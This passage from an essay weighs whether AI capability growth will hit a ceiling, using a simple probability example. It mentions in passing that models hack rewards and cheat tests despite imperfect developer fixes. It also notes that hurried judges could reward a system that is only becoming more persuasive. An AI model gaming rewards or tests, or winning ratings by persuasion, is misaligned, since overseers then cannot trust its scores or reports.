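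Manheim could also reply that he expected growth to continue wherever developers made rewards hard enough to hack. Developers repair their tests and try to train models not to cheat, and growth might have stopped if they hadn't. But their protections have been far from perfect, so growth to the present level did not require perfect ones.

None of this rules out a higher ceiling. Suppose that a few years ago someone thought three possibilities equally likely: a ceiling at a level that AI has now passed, a higher ceiling, and no ceiling. Growth past that level eliminates the first possibility and leaves the other two equally likely. The person's confidence that there is some ceiling should fall from two thirds to a half, while their confidence in a higher one should rise from a third to a half.

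The evidence is weakest on whether human judgement sets a limit, because most of the record covers work that can be scored without relying on a person's opinion. Where people are the only judges, systems still do worse than experts but are improving. We would expect to see this whether there were a limit just above human level or no limit at all. It may also be hard to notice when systems reach such a limit, because hurried judges would keep giving higher ratings to a system that was only becoming more persuasive.
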